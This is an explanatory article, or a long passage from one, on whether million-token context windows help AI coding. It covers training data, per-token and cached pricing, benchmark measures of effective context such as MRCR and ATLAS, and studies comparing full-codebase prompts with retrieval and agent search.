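The table shows that memory is a much weaker reason for windows to stop at a million tokens than it was in 2024, at least for makers who adopt designs like these. At 890 bytes per token, ten million tokens would fit in 9 gigabytes. The table doesn't show which design is best, because the models differ greatly in size and ability.

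### The shortage of long training texts

A model that can process a million tokens must still learn to use them, and few texts are that long. When Gemini 1.5 came out, Willison estimated that a million tokens was around seven novels. Developers can fill the space by joining unrelated documents, but the later documents don't depend on the earlier ones, so the model learns nothing from looking back that far. DeepSeek packs separate documents together for efficiency, but it blocked attention between them while training V4.

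Code is one of the better sources of long training text, because files in a repository refer to one another. Yet few repositories on GitHub exceed 100,000 lines, so most codebases would not fill a million-token window. For V4, DeepSeek made a special effort to collect long documents, prioritizing scientific papers and technical reports, but a typical paper is tens of thousands of tokens long at most.

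Long training examples are also expensive, which discourages developers from using them. DeepSeek started training V4 on sequences of 4,000 tokens and lengthened them in steps to 16,000, 64,000 and finally a million. Only the last stage trained the model to connect passages hundreds of thousands of tokens apart. This is one reason to expect a model to use a long window less well than a short one, even if its architecture handles both.

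### What developers pay

Model makers charge by the token, with separate rates for input and output. In late 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. GPT-6 Astra costs $10 and $50, and Kimi K3 costs $3 and $15. Output costs five times as much as input for all three, largely because a model can process many input tokens at once but has to generate output tokens one at a time.

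Some makers also charge more for long prompts. When a prompt for GPT-6 Astra exceeds 272,000 tokens, OpenAI doubles the input price and raises the output price by half for the entire request. A prompt of exactly 272,000 tokens costs $2.72, and one more token brings it to $5.44. The largest prompt the model accepts, 922,000 tokens, costs $18.44, excluding output.

Willison crossed a threshold like this in April 2025, when he gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the full code of one of his projects and a discussion of a proposed change. The prompt was 202,680 tokens long, and he calculated that the request would have cost 63 cents at the paid rate. Google doubled its input price for prompts above 200,000 tokens, so the last 2,680 tokens added about 26 cents.

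These surcharges are becoming less common. Anthropic introduced one in August 2025, doubling the input price of Claude Sonnet 4 above 200,000 tokens, and dropped it for its newer models in March 2026. Google still doubles the input price of Gemini 3.1 Pro above 200,000 tokens, from $2 to $4, but charges a single rate at any length for the newer Gemini 4 Argon, according to Puter's *Gemini API Pricing* (2026), a third-party guide. Even with a flat price, long prompts may cost the provider more per token, with short prompts subsidising them. However, DeepSeek's nearly flat curve shows that the provider's cost per token can stay almost constant as prompts get longer.

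### Prompt caching and a session of fifty turns

For coding agents, resending the same tokens matters more than surcharges. A model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so the harness resends the whole session at every turn, including the specification, the code so far, and every command with its output. Suppose an agent works for 50 turns and each turn adds 5,000 tokens. The first request has 5,000 tokens, the second 10,000, and the last 250,000. The total is 5,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 6,375,000 input tokens, although the session itself is only 250,000 tokens long.

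With prompt caching, the provider keeps the key-value cache after a request and reuses it if the next request starts with the same tokens, so the model doesn't have to process them again. Google offered this for Gemini in May 2024, at half the normal input price plus an hourly storage fee. OpenAI now charges a tenth of the input price for cached tokens on GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic charges a fortieth on Claude Fable 5.2. Both companies charge 25% more than the input price when they first write a token to the cache. Google Cloud will begin charging for cache writes with Gemini 4 in January 2027.

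In the 50-turn session, the provider stores each of the 250,000 tokens once and reads 6,125,000 tokens from the cache. On GPT-6 Astra, storing costs 0.25 × $12.50 = $3.13 and reading costs 6.125 × $1 = $6.13. The total is about $9.25, compared with $63.75 without caching. The table gives the same calculation for three other models, with rates per million tokens. The price for GPT-6.1 Sol comes from OpenAI's *Flagship models*. The table uses Claude Fable 5.1 instead of its successor because Anthropic gives a full set of caching rates for Fable 5.1.

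| Model | Input | Storing in cache | Reading from cache | 50 turns without caching | 50 turns with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $12.50 | $1.00 | $63.75 | $9.25 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $10.00 | $12.50 | $0.25 | $63.75 | $4.66 |
| Kimi K3 | $3.00 | $3.00 | $0.30 | $19.13 | $2.59 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2.00 | $2.50 | $0.10 | $12.75 | $1.24 |

Output tokens add to the input cost. If the model wrote a fifth of the session, or 50,000 tokens, that would add $2.50 at the rate for Astra or Fable 5.1, more than half of Fable's cached input bill. Real sessions also sometimes miss the cache. Kimi's reported cache hit rate for coding work is more than 90% of input tokens, compared with 96% in the example.

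Caching makes it affordable to keep a whole codebase in context. Loading a program of 750,000 tokens into Claude Fable 5.1 costs $9.38, and each further question about it costs 19 cents plus the cost of the answer. An agent's total cost still grows with the square of the number of turns. Extending the 50-turn session to 200 turns would fill a million-token window and bring the total input to 100.5 million tokens, which would cost $1,005 without caching and about $37 with it.

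The savings also depend on leaving the earlier text unchanged. Each cache entry depends on all the tokens before it, so a change near the beginning makes the later entries unusable. At turn 50 on Claude Fable 5.1, the input costs about 12 cents if the cache is intact, but $3.13 if the harness has just corrected a line in the specification at the top, because the provider must process all 250,000 tokens again. A slow test run can have the same effect by letting the cache expire, since the cheaper of Anthropic's two storage options lasts only five minutes. The other lasts an hour but costs $20 per million tokens stored.

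## How much of the window a model uses

The argument's second premise is that a model uses everything in its window. Researchers test this by giving a model the same kind of task at different input lengths. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on inputs of 8,000 to a million tokens. Scores over the whole range were 24.3% lower on average than scores over inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Newer models have closed much of the gap on some tasks. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on a demanding retrieval test with inputs of up to a million tokens.

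A model's effective context is the input length up to which it still does a given task about as well as it does on short inputs. To get a number out of this, let s(ℓ) be the model's score on inputs of ℓ tokens, and let ℓ₀ be a short length, such as 8,000 tokens. If "about as well" means losing no more than a tenth of the score, the effective context is the largest length L for which:

s(ℓ) ≥ 0.9 × s(ℓ₀) at every tested length ℓ up to L

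The definition includes a task because tasks differ in how much of the input they require. A model needs one line to find where a program sets the title of its main window, but it needs every line to count the places where the program opens a file without closing it.

### Tests from easy to hard

The best-known test is the needle in a haystack. A tester plants one sentence in a long text about something else and asks the model a question that the sentence answers. *Context Rot* (2025), a technical report by the AI search database company Chroma, includes an example. The planted sentence gives a college classmate's best writing tip, which was to write every week, and the tester asks what the classmate's best writing advice was. The question and the sentence share most of their important words, so the model can find the answer by matching words, and recent models get nearly perfect scores.

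In a multi-round co-reference resolution (MRCR) test, the model receives a long conversation in which the user has made several almost identical requests, and it has to return the answer to one of them. For example, the user might ask for a poem about rain eight times, with requests for poems about snow and stories about rain in between, and then ask for the sixth poem about rain. Matching the words of the question is not enough, because all eight poems match, so the model also has to keep track of their order. CodingFleet, a website about AI coding tools, compares this to working in a codebase where several files contain a function with the same name.

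GraphWalks gives the model a long list of arrows between points to follow. If the arrows were A→B, A→C, B→D, C→D and D→E, a breadth-first search question might be which points are two steps from A, and the answer would be D. A parents question might be which points have an arrow leading to D, and the answer would be B and C. The real test has far more arrows and uses meaningless strings of letters and digits as names.

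GraphWalks scores are F1 scores, calculated as 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of listed points that are correct and R is the share of correct points that the model listed. A model that answers only "B" to the parents question has P = 1 and R = 0.5, so it scores 0.67.

NoLiMa is a needle test in which the question and the planted sentence share almost no words. One question is which character has been to Helsinki, and the planted sentence is that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. Answering requires knowing that the museum is in Helsinki, and 72.4% of NoLiMa's pairs require outside knowledge of this kind. Programmers also often ask questions that share few words with the relevant code. For example, someone may want to know where a program locks out users who mistype their password, when the code only adds one to a variable called "strikes" and then freezes an account.

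In an aggregation task, no single passage contains the answer. To count how many of 5,000 customer messages complain about late delivery, a model has to judge every message and keep a running total, and any complaint it misses makes the count wrong. OOLong, the aggregation test in ATLAS, gives partial credit for a close number.

These tests get harder in other ways as the input gets longer. A longer GraphWalks input contains a larger graph, and Chroma notes that this makes it difficult to say how much of a drop in the score comes from length. Aggregation tests have the same problem, because a longer input usually contains more items to count.

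### Effective context on one test

OpenAI publishes MRCR scores for ranges of input length. The table gives the scores, as CodingFleet reproduces them, for two models from the first half of 2026 on the version of the test with eight near-identical requests.

| Input length in tokens | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 to 8,000 | 97.3% | 98.1% |
| 8,000 to 16,000 | 91.4% | 93.0% |
| 32,000 to 64,000 | 90.5% | 90.0% |
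| 64,000 to 128,000 | 86.0% | 83.1% |
| 128,000 to 256,000 | 79.3% | 87.5% |
| 256,000 to 512,000 | 57.5% | 81.5% |
| 512,000 to 1 million | 36.6% | 74.0% |

If effective context is the longest input at which a model keeps at least 90% of its short-input score, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 both have an effective context of 64,000 tokens, about a sixteenth of their windows. If the threshold is 80%, GPT-5.4 reaches 256,000 tokens and GPT-5.5 reaches 512,000. The stricter threshold makes the two models look equal, although GPT-5.5 scored twice as high on the longest inputs. An effective context is therefore hard to interpret without its threshold, and the full curve of score against input length is more useful.

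A model's score can also vary widely depending on what it is asked about the same input. Agentpedia, a website that quotes figures from Anthropic's documentation, lists GraphWalks scores for Claude Mythos 5, a close relative of Claude Fable 5. On million-token graphs, the model scored 97.5 on parents questions and 79.4 on breadth-first search. To find a point's parents, the model has to find every arrow that leads to that point. In a breadth-first search, each step depends on the one before, so if the model misses a point early on, it also misses everything beyond that point.

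Effective context is also measured relative to a model's score on short inputs, which may be poor. CL-bench, a benchmark by Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), has 1,899 tasks that depend on material no model could have learned in training, such as the rules of an invented game or the syntax of a new programming language. All the necessary information is in the input, which averages only 10,400 tokens. Ten leading models of the time solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. Without the material, a model solved less than 1%, so the models were learning something from it.

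These inputs are shorter than the average specification in NL2Repo-Bench and would have fitted in the context windows available in 2023. Dou and colleagues traced many failures to models not using information in their input. By the definition above, a model that fails this often at 10,000 tokens could still have an effective context of a million tokens if it failed just as often at that length.

### Chroma's experiments on length

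In July 2025 Chroma tried to isolate the effect of input length. It kept the question and the planted sentence the same and varied only the amount of surrounding text. This text came from essays in some tests and research papers in others. Chroma tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, at eight input lengths and with the sentence in 11 positions.

Accuracy fell as the inputs grew, although the task was no harder. It fell faster when the planted sentence was less similar to the question. The better models answered even those questions well on short inputs, so the wording alone was not too difficult for them.

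Chroma then added distractors, which are sentences close to the correct answer but wrong. One attributed the best tip to a college professor instead of a classmate, and another gave a tip the writer no longer believed in. A single distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the effects were larger on longer inputs. Claude models tended to reply that they could not find the answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer.

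Chroma sells retrieval software, so it benefits if developers decide not to put everything in the window. But it published its code, and later research by others has found the same general pattern. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, measured how often 35 downloadable models invent answers. Roig generated documents from a database and asked about people and things that appear nowhere in them, so any specific answer had to be invented. At 32,000 tokens, the lowest rate of invented answers was 1.19%. It nearly tripled at 128,000 tokens, and at 200,000 every model was above 10%.

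The last figure overstates the trend somewhat, because only 11 of the 35 models could take 200,000 tokens. Those 11 did not include GLM 4.5, which invented fewer than 2% of its answers in a typical run at 32,000. But accuracy also fell within individual models. Qwen3 Coder 480B, which Alibaba built for programming, answered about 90% of all questions correctly at 32,000 tokens and 71% at 200,000. An agent that invents an answer about a codebase may call a function that doesn't exist.

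### ATLAS

The broadest test so far is ATLAS, which Huang and colleagues at Fudan University and the Chinese delivery company Meituan assembled from nine existing benchmarks. It has 6,438 questions. MRCR, OOLong and GraphWalks test basic skills. Four others test tasks closer to real work: finding the documents that answer a question, learning to classify items from labelled examples, understanding code, and remembering details from long conversations. These seven cover lengths that double from 8,000 to a million tokens, except the code questions, which start at 32,000. The last two contain difficult questions about documents of fixed lengths.

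Each of the seven produces a curve of scores against length, and Huang and colleagues reduce the curve to one number, the area under it divided by its width:

AUC = Σ (ℓᵢ₊₁ − ℓᵢ) × (sᵢ + sᵢ₊₁) / 2 ÷ (ℓₙ − ℓ₀)

Suppose a model scores 90 at 256,000 tokens, 80 at 512,000 and 60 at 1,024,000. It averages 85 over the first interval and 70 over the second. The second interval counts double because it is twice as wide, so the weighted average is 75. Over the full range from 8,000 to a million tokens, the interval above 512,000 has about half the weight.

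The final score is the harmonic mean of three averages, 3 / (1/B + 1/C + 1/S), where B is for basic skills, C for applied tasks and S for fixed-length documents. This pulls the score towards a model's weakest area. Averages of 80, 80 and 40 give 60, whereas an ordinary mean would give 67. Huang and colleagues calculate the score once for lengths up to 128,000 tokens and once for lengths up to a million. The table shows the eight models with the highest scores up to 128,000 tokens, and GLM-4.7, which declined the most of all 26 models.

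| Model | Window in tokens | Score up to 128,000 | Score up to a million | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | about 1 million | 77.8 | 68.5 | 12.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 1 million | 77.1 | 70.5 | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | about 1 million | 74.6 | 67.8 | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 400,000 | 73.7 | 58.2 | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | about 1 million | 73.4 | 63.2 | 13.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | about 1 million | 73.0 | 62.6 | 14.2% |
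| Gemini 3 Flash | about 1 million | 72.0 | 63.1 | 12.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | about 1 million | 71.6 | 59.1 | 17.4% |
| GLM-4.7, without reasoning | about 200,000 | 39.9 | 15.8 | 60.5% |

The testers cut the middle out of any input that was too long for a model, so part of the 24.3% average decline has little to do with how well models use their windows. Huang and colleagues present GPT-5.2 as a striking case of decline because it fell from fourth place to eighth, but its window holds only 400,000 tokens. GLM-4.7 scored 30.1 at 128,000 tokens and 7.0 at 256,000, which exceeded its window. The seven models in the table with windows of about a million tokens declined by 12.5% on average, about half the figure for all 26.

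The scoring also makes the decline look smaller than it was. A third of the final score comes from fixed-length documents, which are the same in both calculations, so that part cannot fall. Without them, those seven models lost about 22% on the basic skills and 14% on the applied tasks. These figures compare averages over a range, and the drop at exactly a million tokens is usually larger. Claude Opus 4.6 still did well, losing 13% and 12%.

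The losses depended heavily on the task, and across the 26 models they were largest on MRCR and document search. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85.0 on MRCR over lengths up to 128,000 tokens and 49.7 over lengths up to a million, but it scored 98.3 on learning from labelled examples over the full range. A model can overlook many of several thousand labelled examples and still classify well, but it can't reproduce the sixth poem about rain if it overlooks that poem.

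Code understanding declined much less in nearly every model. Huang and colleagues suggest that code questions depend more on local structure, so a model can often answer from a few neighbouring functions. But the code scores were also lower to begin with, and GPT-5.2 scored only 41 at up to 128,000 tokens. Many of the questions are also multiple choice, so a model that has lost track of the code can still guess some answers correctly.

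Models that write out their reasoning before answering declined less as a group. Eleven of the fifteen lost under 25%, while the models that don't lost between 19.8% and 60.5%. Huang and colleagues caution that this is only a correlation, and their results for three models tested both with and without reasoning give a reason to doubt that reasoning is the cause. Qwen3.5 declined by 23% with reasoning and 20% without, GLM-5 by 31% and 25%, and Kimi K2.5 by 27% and 32%. Reasoning raised the overall scores of all three but reduced the decline only for Kimi K2.5.

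A full run of ATLAS takes about 1.7 billion input tokens per model, and the million-token questions account for about 45% of them. At Claude Fable 5.2's price, the input alone would cost nearly $14,000, which helps explain why tests at full length are rare and small. Most of the ATLAS benchmarks have about 100 questions at each length, so a score of 50 on one benchmark at one length has a margin of error of about ten points. For the combined scores, the margin is one or two points for most models.

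### Why accuracy falls with length

One explanation is that attention gets diluted. Attention weights add up to one, so each token added to the window takes some weight from the others. Suppose the one relevant token has an attention score 10 higher than each of N irrelevant ones. Its weight is then e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + N), which is 96% among 1,000 irrelevant tokens and 2% among a million. To keep 96% among a million, the relevant token's lead would have to grow from 10 to about 17.

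A real model has many heads and layers and can learn to score relevant tokens further above the rest, so dilution doesn't set a fixed limit. YaRN's sharper attention weights help to counter dilution, and sparse attention avoids most of it by reading only selected entries. Chroma's finding that plain filler lowers accuracy is consistent with dilution, but also with several other explanations.

Models also get little training on tokens that are very far apart, because long texts are scarce and take a lot of compute to train on. Even in a million-token sequence, only 1% of token pairs are more than 900,000 tokens apart. Huang and colleagues note that 128,000 tokens is the longest length at which most of their models were still in or near their training range, and that many scores dropped sharply beyond it. But some scores dropped because the text didn't fit in the window, which weakens this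 evidence. In Chroma's tests, the Qwen models needed YaRN to extend their windows from 32,768 to 131,072 tokens, so unfamiliar positions may have contributed to their decline.

A passage's position in the input seems to matter less than it once did. Research from 2023 found that models often overlooked material in the middle of a long input, a problem known as "lost in the middle". Two years later, Chroma tested 11 positions and found no notable difference between them, at least for simple planted sentences.

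The evidence is most direct for the effect of distractors, because Chroma added them itself and could compare the results with and without them. Codebases are full of distractors, such as an old version of a function next to its replacement, a test that imitates the real code, or two settings with nearly the same name. A larger window has room for more of them, and a developer who loads the whole repository to make sure the right file is included also loads everything that resembles it.

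Longer inputs can worsen a model's performance even when it finds the right passage. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), Yufeng Du and colleagues tested five models on mathematics, question answering and coding. Even when the models could recite all the relevant material perfectly, their performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as the inputs grew. It still fell when the filler was only blank space, and even when the researchers blocked the models' attention to the filler. Blocked filler can't distract a model or dilute its attention, so some of the loss must have another cause. Performance partly recovered when the model first recited the relevant passages and then solved the problem from that shorter text.

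### How far newer models have closed the gap

All the models Chroma tested and most of those in ATLAS are now out of date, and their successors do better on long inputs. The table compares scores near a million tokens with scores on shorter inputs. The two versions of MRCR are different tests, so only scores on the same version are comparable.

| Test | Model | Score on shorter inputs | Score near a million tokens |
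|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's MRCR | GPT-5.4 | 57.5% | 36.6% |
| OpenAI's MRCR | GPT-5.5 | 81.5% | 74.0% |
| OpenAI's MRCR | GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| OpenAI's MRCR | GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 96.3% |
| Google's MRCR | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.3% | 26.6% |
| Google's MRCR | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 91.8% | 54.0% |
| GraphWalks, breadth-first search | Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 | 68.1 |
| GraphWalks, breadth-first search | Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 | 79.4 |

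For OpenAI's models, the shorter inputs are 256,000 to 512,000 tokens long, and the longer ones are 512,000 to a million. The GraphWalks scores are for 256,000 tokens and a million. Google's figure for shorter inputs is an average up to 128,000 tokens, but its figure for longer inputs is for exactly a million, which makes the drop look a little steeper.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 doubled GPT-5.4's score on the longest inputs. GPT-5.6 Sol did not improve on that, but Astra removed most of the remaining errors. Astra's 96.3% is less than a tenth below even a perfect short-input score, so its effective context on MRCR appears to cover nearly the whole window, compared with 64,000 tokens for GPT-5.5. Willison wrote that OpenAI "may have vanquished" one of the lasting problems of long inputs. However, OpenAI reports the best score across effort settings, so customers who choose a cheaper setting may see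 lower accuracy.

Some models still do worse on very long inputs. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), published with the model in July, reports that the model scored twice as high as its predecessor at a million tokens, but it still does far worse at that length than on shorter inputs. Mythos 5's breadth-first search score also falls by about an eighth between 256,000 tokens and a million.

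MRCR is also a poor guide to how well a model works with code. Huang and colleagues compared how the 26 models in ATLAS ranked on MRCR and on code at lengths up to 128,000 tokens and found a correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Qwen3.6-Plus came first on MRCR and 22nd on code. Kimi K2.6 scored only 36 on MRCR but 66 on code, well ahead of GPT-5.2, which had scored 88 on MRCR. The only long-context results in OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra are from MRCR, so Astra's near-perfect score is weak evidence that it would use a million tokens of code equally well.

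## What a model can do with an entire codebase in view

The argument's third premise is that models fail at large programs because they can't see the whole project. Researchers test this by giving the same model more or less of an existing codebase, and their results so far suggest that missing files cause only a minority of the failures. In *RepoReasoner*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to predict what a piece of code would output. Even when given exactly the files each question depended on, the models failed at least 73% as often as they did with files chosen by keyword search.

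### Tasks that need every file

Some tasks involve every file in a project, but few need all the files at once. One part of a program uses another through a set of functions called an interface, and renaming those functions means changing every call to them. One missed call can crash the program, but each change is small, and a model can make them file by file. Translating a project to another programming language also involves every file, but to translate one file, the model mainly needs that file and the interfaces of the files it uses, which take up much less room than their full code.

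A bug fix usually changes only a few files, but it isn't clear at the start which ones. If a game shows the wrong score after loading, the fault could be in the code that draws the score, loads it or saves it. The model has to trace the value back from file to file until it finds the mistake.

When a model checks code against a long specification, how much code it must read depends on the requirement. A rule about how the program reads dates may concern a single function, but a rule that the program must never write a password to a log applies to every file, and missing a single violation makes the model's answer wrong.

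Questions about architecture, or how the parts of a program fit together, come closest to needing the whole codebase in context at once. Even for these, a model can read the files one at a time and write a line of notes about each, provided it knows what to note. If it notes only what each file does, for example, it will miss that two files use incompatible date formats.

Writing documentation for a whole module also depends on a broad view of the code. *Can Vision-Language Models Handle Long-Context Code?* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of shrinking code to fit a context window. One deletes the passages that seem least relevant. The other, which the paper proposes, turns all the code into images that a model reads at reduced sharpness. At about the same compression, using images scored almost 37 points higher on module documentation. Deleting passages suited tasks where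 the evidence was in one place and exact symbols mattered.

### Missing files and distracting files

Suppose a programmer wants to rename the function get_price to get_net_price in an online shop's code. A text search finds 40 calls in 25 files. It misses the export script, which builds the function's name as it runs by joining "get_" to the name of each column in a spreadsheet. After the renaming, the export crashes when it reaches the price column. A model could have noticed this problem beforehand if it had read the export script as well as the files the search found.

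Zhong and colleagues describe a case from a code-completion benchmark in which a model had to write a line creating a SingleCellSelection object. The class definition showed what information the object needed, but a program that trims long inputs had scored each piece of code separately, given the definition a low score and deleted it. The model then wrote an incorrect line that used a different class.

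Extra files can also do harm. If a game awards 10 points for a coin instead of 100, the fix may be one digit in one file. Adding 200 other files to the context can't improve that fix, but if they include an old copy of the scoring code, the model could edit that copy by mistake.

*LongCodeBench* (Rando, Kyuragi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can fix real bugs when given many files from a repository. Each prompt contained every file the project's programmers changed to fix the bug, and random files from the same repository filled the remaining space. Prompts averaged 8 files at 32,000 tokens and 203 at a million. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 29% of the bugs at 32,000 tokens, 15% at 128,000 and 3% at 256,000. Gemini 2.5 Pro fixed between 22% and 25% at lengths up to 256,000 tokens, then fell to 12% and finally to 7% at a million. The bugs were different at each length, so some of the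 decline may come from harder bugs.

### Answering questions about a codebase

The other half of LongCodeBench has 443 multiple-choice questions about 98 repositories, with the full repository in the prompt. Rando and colleagues based the questions on discussions between each project's users and developers, and discarded any question that GPT-4 could answer without seeing the code. Most models did about as well on large repositories as on small ones. GPT-4.1 answered 73% correctly at 32,000 tokens and 80% at a million, although it fixed no more than 2% of the bugs at any length.

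The answer options helped the models a great deal. In *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models*, Maharaj, Menon and colleagues (2026) repeated part of the test with newer models and then removed the options. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score at 32,000 tokens fell from 80.5% to 42.5%. On a public hospital-payment program written in COBOL, an old business language, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94% with options and 32% without them at 512,000 tokens. Scores on ATLAS's multiple-choice code questions may also depend on the answer options.

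Maharaj and colleagues also asked the same 114 questions about four large Java projects at every context length, so harder questions can't explain any decline. Without answer options to choose from, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 64% at 32,000 tokens to 53.5% at about a million, while the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell only from 72% to 69%.

### Reasoning with the right files in view

RepoReasoner separates the effect of missing files from the difficulty of the reasoning. Wang and colleagues took 858 checks from the tests of Python projects, hid the expected value in each, and asked the models to work it out. In one check, the hidden value is the dimensions of a temperature map in a climate program. The test includes 90 latitudes and 180 longitudes, but the answer is 90 by 180 by 1, because code in other files adds a third dimension.

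The researchers had run each test and recorded which files it used, so they could supply exactly those files. In other runs, they ranked files by keyword and supplied the top results, up to 10,000 or 30,000 tokens. The last column of the table shows the failure rate with the files each test used, divided by the failure rate with 10,000 tokens of search results.

| Model | Right files | 10,000 tokens by keyword | 30,000 tokens by keyword | Failures that remain with the right files |
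|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.1% | 58.5% | 58.3% | 74% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 66.6% | 54.1% | 55.0% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.4% | 53.9% | 52.0% | 82% |
| Qwen3-235B | 60.7% | 50.7% | 51.9% | 80% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B | 51.9% | 40.4% | 37.8% | 81% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 50.8% | 36.0% | 40.3% | 77% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 46.8% | 34.1% | 36.7% | 81% |

Putting the right files in view raised every score by 8 to 15 points. Tripling the number of search results helped four models and hurt three, mostly by small amounts. Most of the remaining failures were wrong values, but some were correct values in the wrong format, which the scoring counted as errors.

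Models also struggled to trace which files a test would run. Even when Wang and colleagues supplied only files that belonged to the answer, DeepSeek-R1 named just 36% of the files in the full chain, though 95% of the files it named were correct. The 20,000-token limit may have kept some files out of the prompt, which would make the 36% figure too low. All seven models are also old by now, and newer ones may do better because they reason better across files, not because they have larger windows.

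### Three ways to supply the code

A developer can put the whole codebase in the prompt, as in the LongCodeBench questions. The model then sees everything, relevant or not.

Retrieval instead selects passages automatically. A program first splits the codebase into passages and converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each question, it then gives the model the passages whose embeddings are most similar to the question's. How the program splits the code matters. In *SWE-QA* (2025), a benchmark of 720 questions about 15 Python projects, one version of retrieval splits the code by function. Another uses blocks of 500 lines that overlap by 100, which keeps short functions whole in at least one block.

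An agent can also search the codebase on its own by listing folders, opening files and running commands such as grep, which finds every line containing a given text. It can use each result to choose its next search. Some tools give this work to a second agent, called a sub-agent, which has its own context window and returns only a short result, so the raw search output doesn't fill the main agent's window.

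### Full prompts against agents

In May 2025, *Putting It All into Context* compared prompts filled with a project's code against two existing systems on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from 12 Python projects. Even Gemini 1.5 Pro's two-million-token window could hold all the project's files for only 21% of the bugs. Removing comments, tests and non-Python files raised that to 85%. For the remaining bugs, the model ranked the files by likely relevance, and the prompt included as many of the highest-ranked files as would fit.

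With Gemini 1.5 Pro, the full prompt solved 38.0% of the bugs. Agentless, which follows set steps to find and repair bugs, solved 32.0%, and the agent CodeAct solved 18.8%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, their scores were much closer, at 50.8%, 47.8% and 46.4%. The full prompt and Agentless both chose the best of eight attempts, while CodeAct's scores seem to come from single attempts, so the comparison was somewhat unfair to CodeAct. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a stronger coding model with a smaller context window, CodeAct solved 58.0%.

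A second experiment tests the third premise more directly. Gemini 1.5 Pro read the codebase and picked six files, and a model then fixed the bug using only those six. When Gemini also wrote the fix, it solved 39.2%, about the same as with the full prompt. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the fix, the result rose to 48.6%. Seeing the rest of the codebase while writing the fix therefore didn't help, but using a model that was better at programming did. Seeing the whole codebase was more useful for choosing the files, where Gemini made 75 errors and Agentless's own search made 88.

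*The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing* (Raju, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports a much worse result for long prompts. GPT-5-nano, a small model, fixed 31% of 100 bugs when it worked as an agent, in sessions that averaged less than 30,000 tokens. When it was given a single 64,000-token prompt that included every file it had to change, it fixed none. Many of its answers had wrong line numbers or changed files that didn't exist.

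The zero is partly due to the answer format. The model had to write its changes as a patch with exact line numbers, and it could not run the code and correct itself. *Putting It All into Context* avoided line numbers by having the model quote the old code and give its replacement. LongCodeBench also required line numbers, which may be why GPT-4.1 fixed so few bugs there even with short prompts.

Hong, Ascoli and Choi (2026) made a more even comparison in *ReCUBE*. They took 20 popular repositories created after January 2025, which were unlikely to be in the models' training data. In each of 366 tasks, they emptied the functions in one file and had a model write them again using the surrounding code and documentation. This material averaged 71,000 tokens and came either in the prompt or as files that an agent could explore. In a third version, the agent also had a toolkit that showed which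 files call the missing functions. The table gives the share of files that passed every test.

| Model | Window in tokens | Everything in the prompt | Agent | Agent with the toolkit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small | 131,000 | 21.8% | 23.8% | 25.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 256,000 | 25.3% | 25.8% | 28.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 400,000 | 33.4% | 31.2% | 38.8% |

Hong and colleagues conclude that exploration helps most when windows are small, and that the advantage disappears as they grow. Their evidence is weak. The longest input was 111,000 tokens, which would have fitted in all three windows, and GPT-5 Mini's score dropped by only about eight files when it worked as an agent. The toolkit made a larger difference. With it, GPT-5 Mini slightly outperformed the full-size GPT-5, which scored 37.6% with everything in the prompt. Most of the files still failed at least one test.

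In a smaller set of tasks, the prompts covered more of each repository and averaged 146,000 tokens. GPT-5 Mini passed 56% of the individual tests, about one percentage point more than with the shorter prompts. Devstral's pass rate dropped by 16 points, mainly because 39% of the prompts no longer fit in its window. A larger window would clearly have helped Devstral, but only by preventing the errors caused by oversized prompts.

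### Retrieval against searching

In *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering*, Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues (2026) gave four models the 720 questions from SWE-QA. The models answered 65.2% correctly with retrieval and 46.2% with a sub-agent that searched the files. Another model graded the answers, and its grades matched a human panel's 84% of the time.

Retrieval outscored the sub-agent by an average of 19 points, mostly because of Gemini 3 Flash, which scored 89.3% with retrieval and 39.7% with the sub-agent. The average gap for the other three models was about nine points. Retrieval's lead was smaller on larger projects, but on the largest, which had 861,000 lines, it was still almost 14 points on a 100-point quality scale.

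The sub-agent was supposed to prevent errors, but Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues traced 41.8% of this method's failures to the handover between the two agents. Usually neither agent detected the problem, and the method gave a confident wrong answer. This is evidence against delegation more than against searching. The retrieval agent could also list folders and open files, so it was not limited to the passages it received. The researchers also cite SWE-Explore, an earlier comparison in which exploration was better than retrieval at finding the lines of code relevant to a fix.

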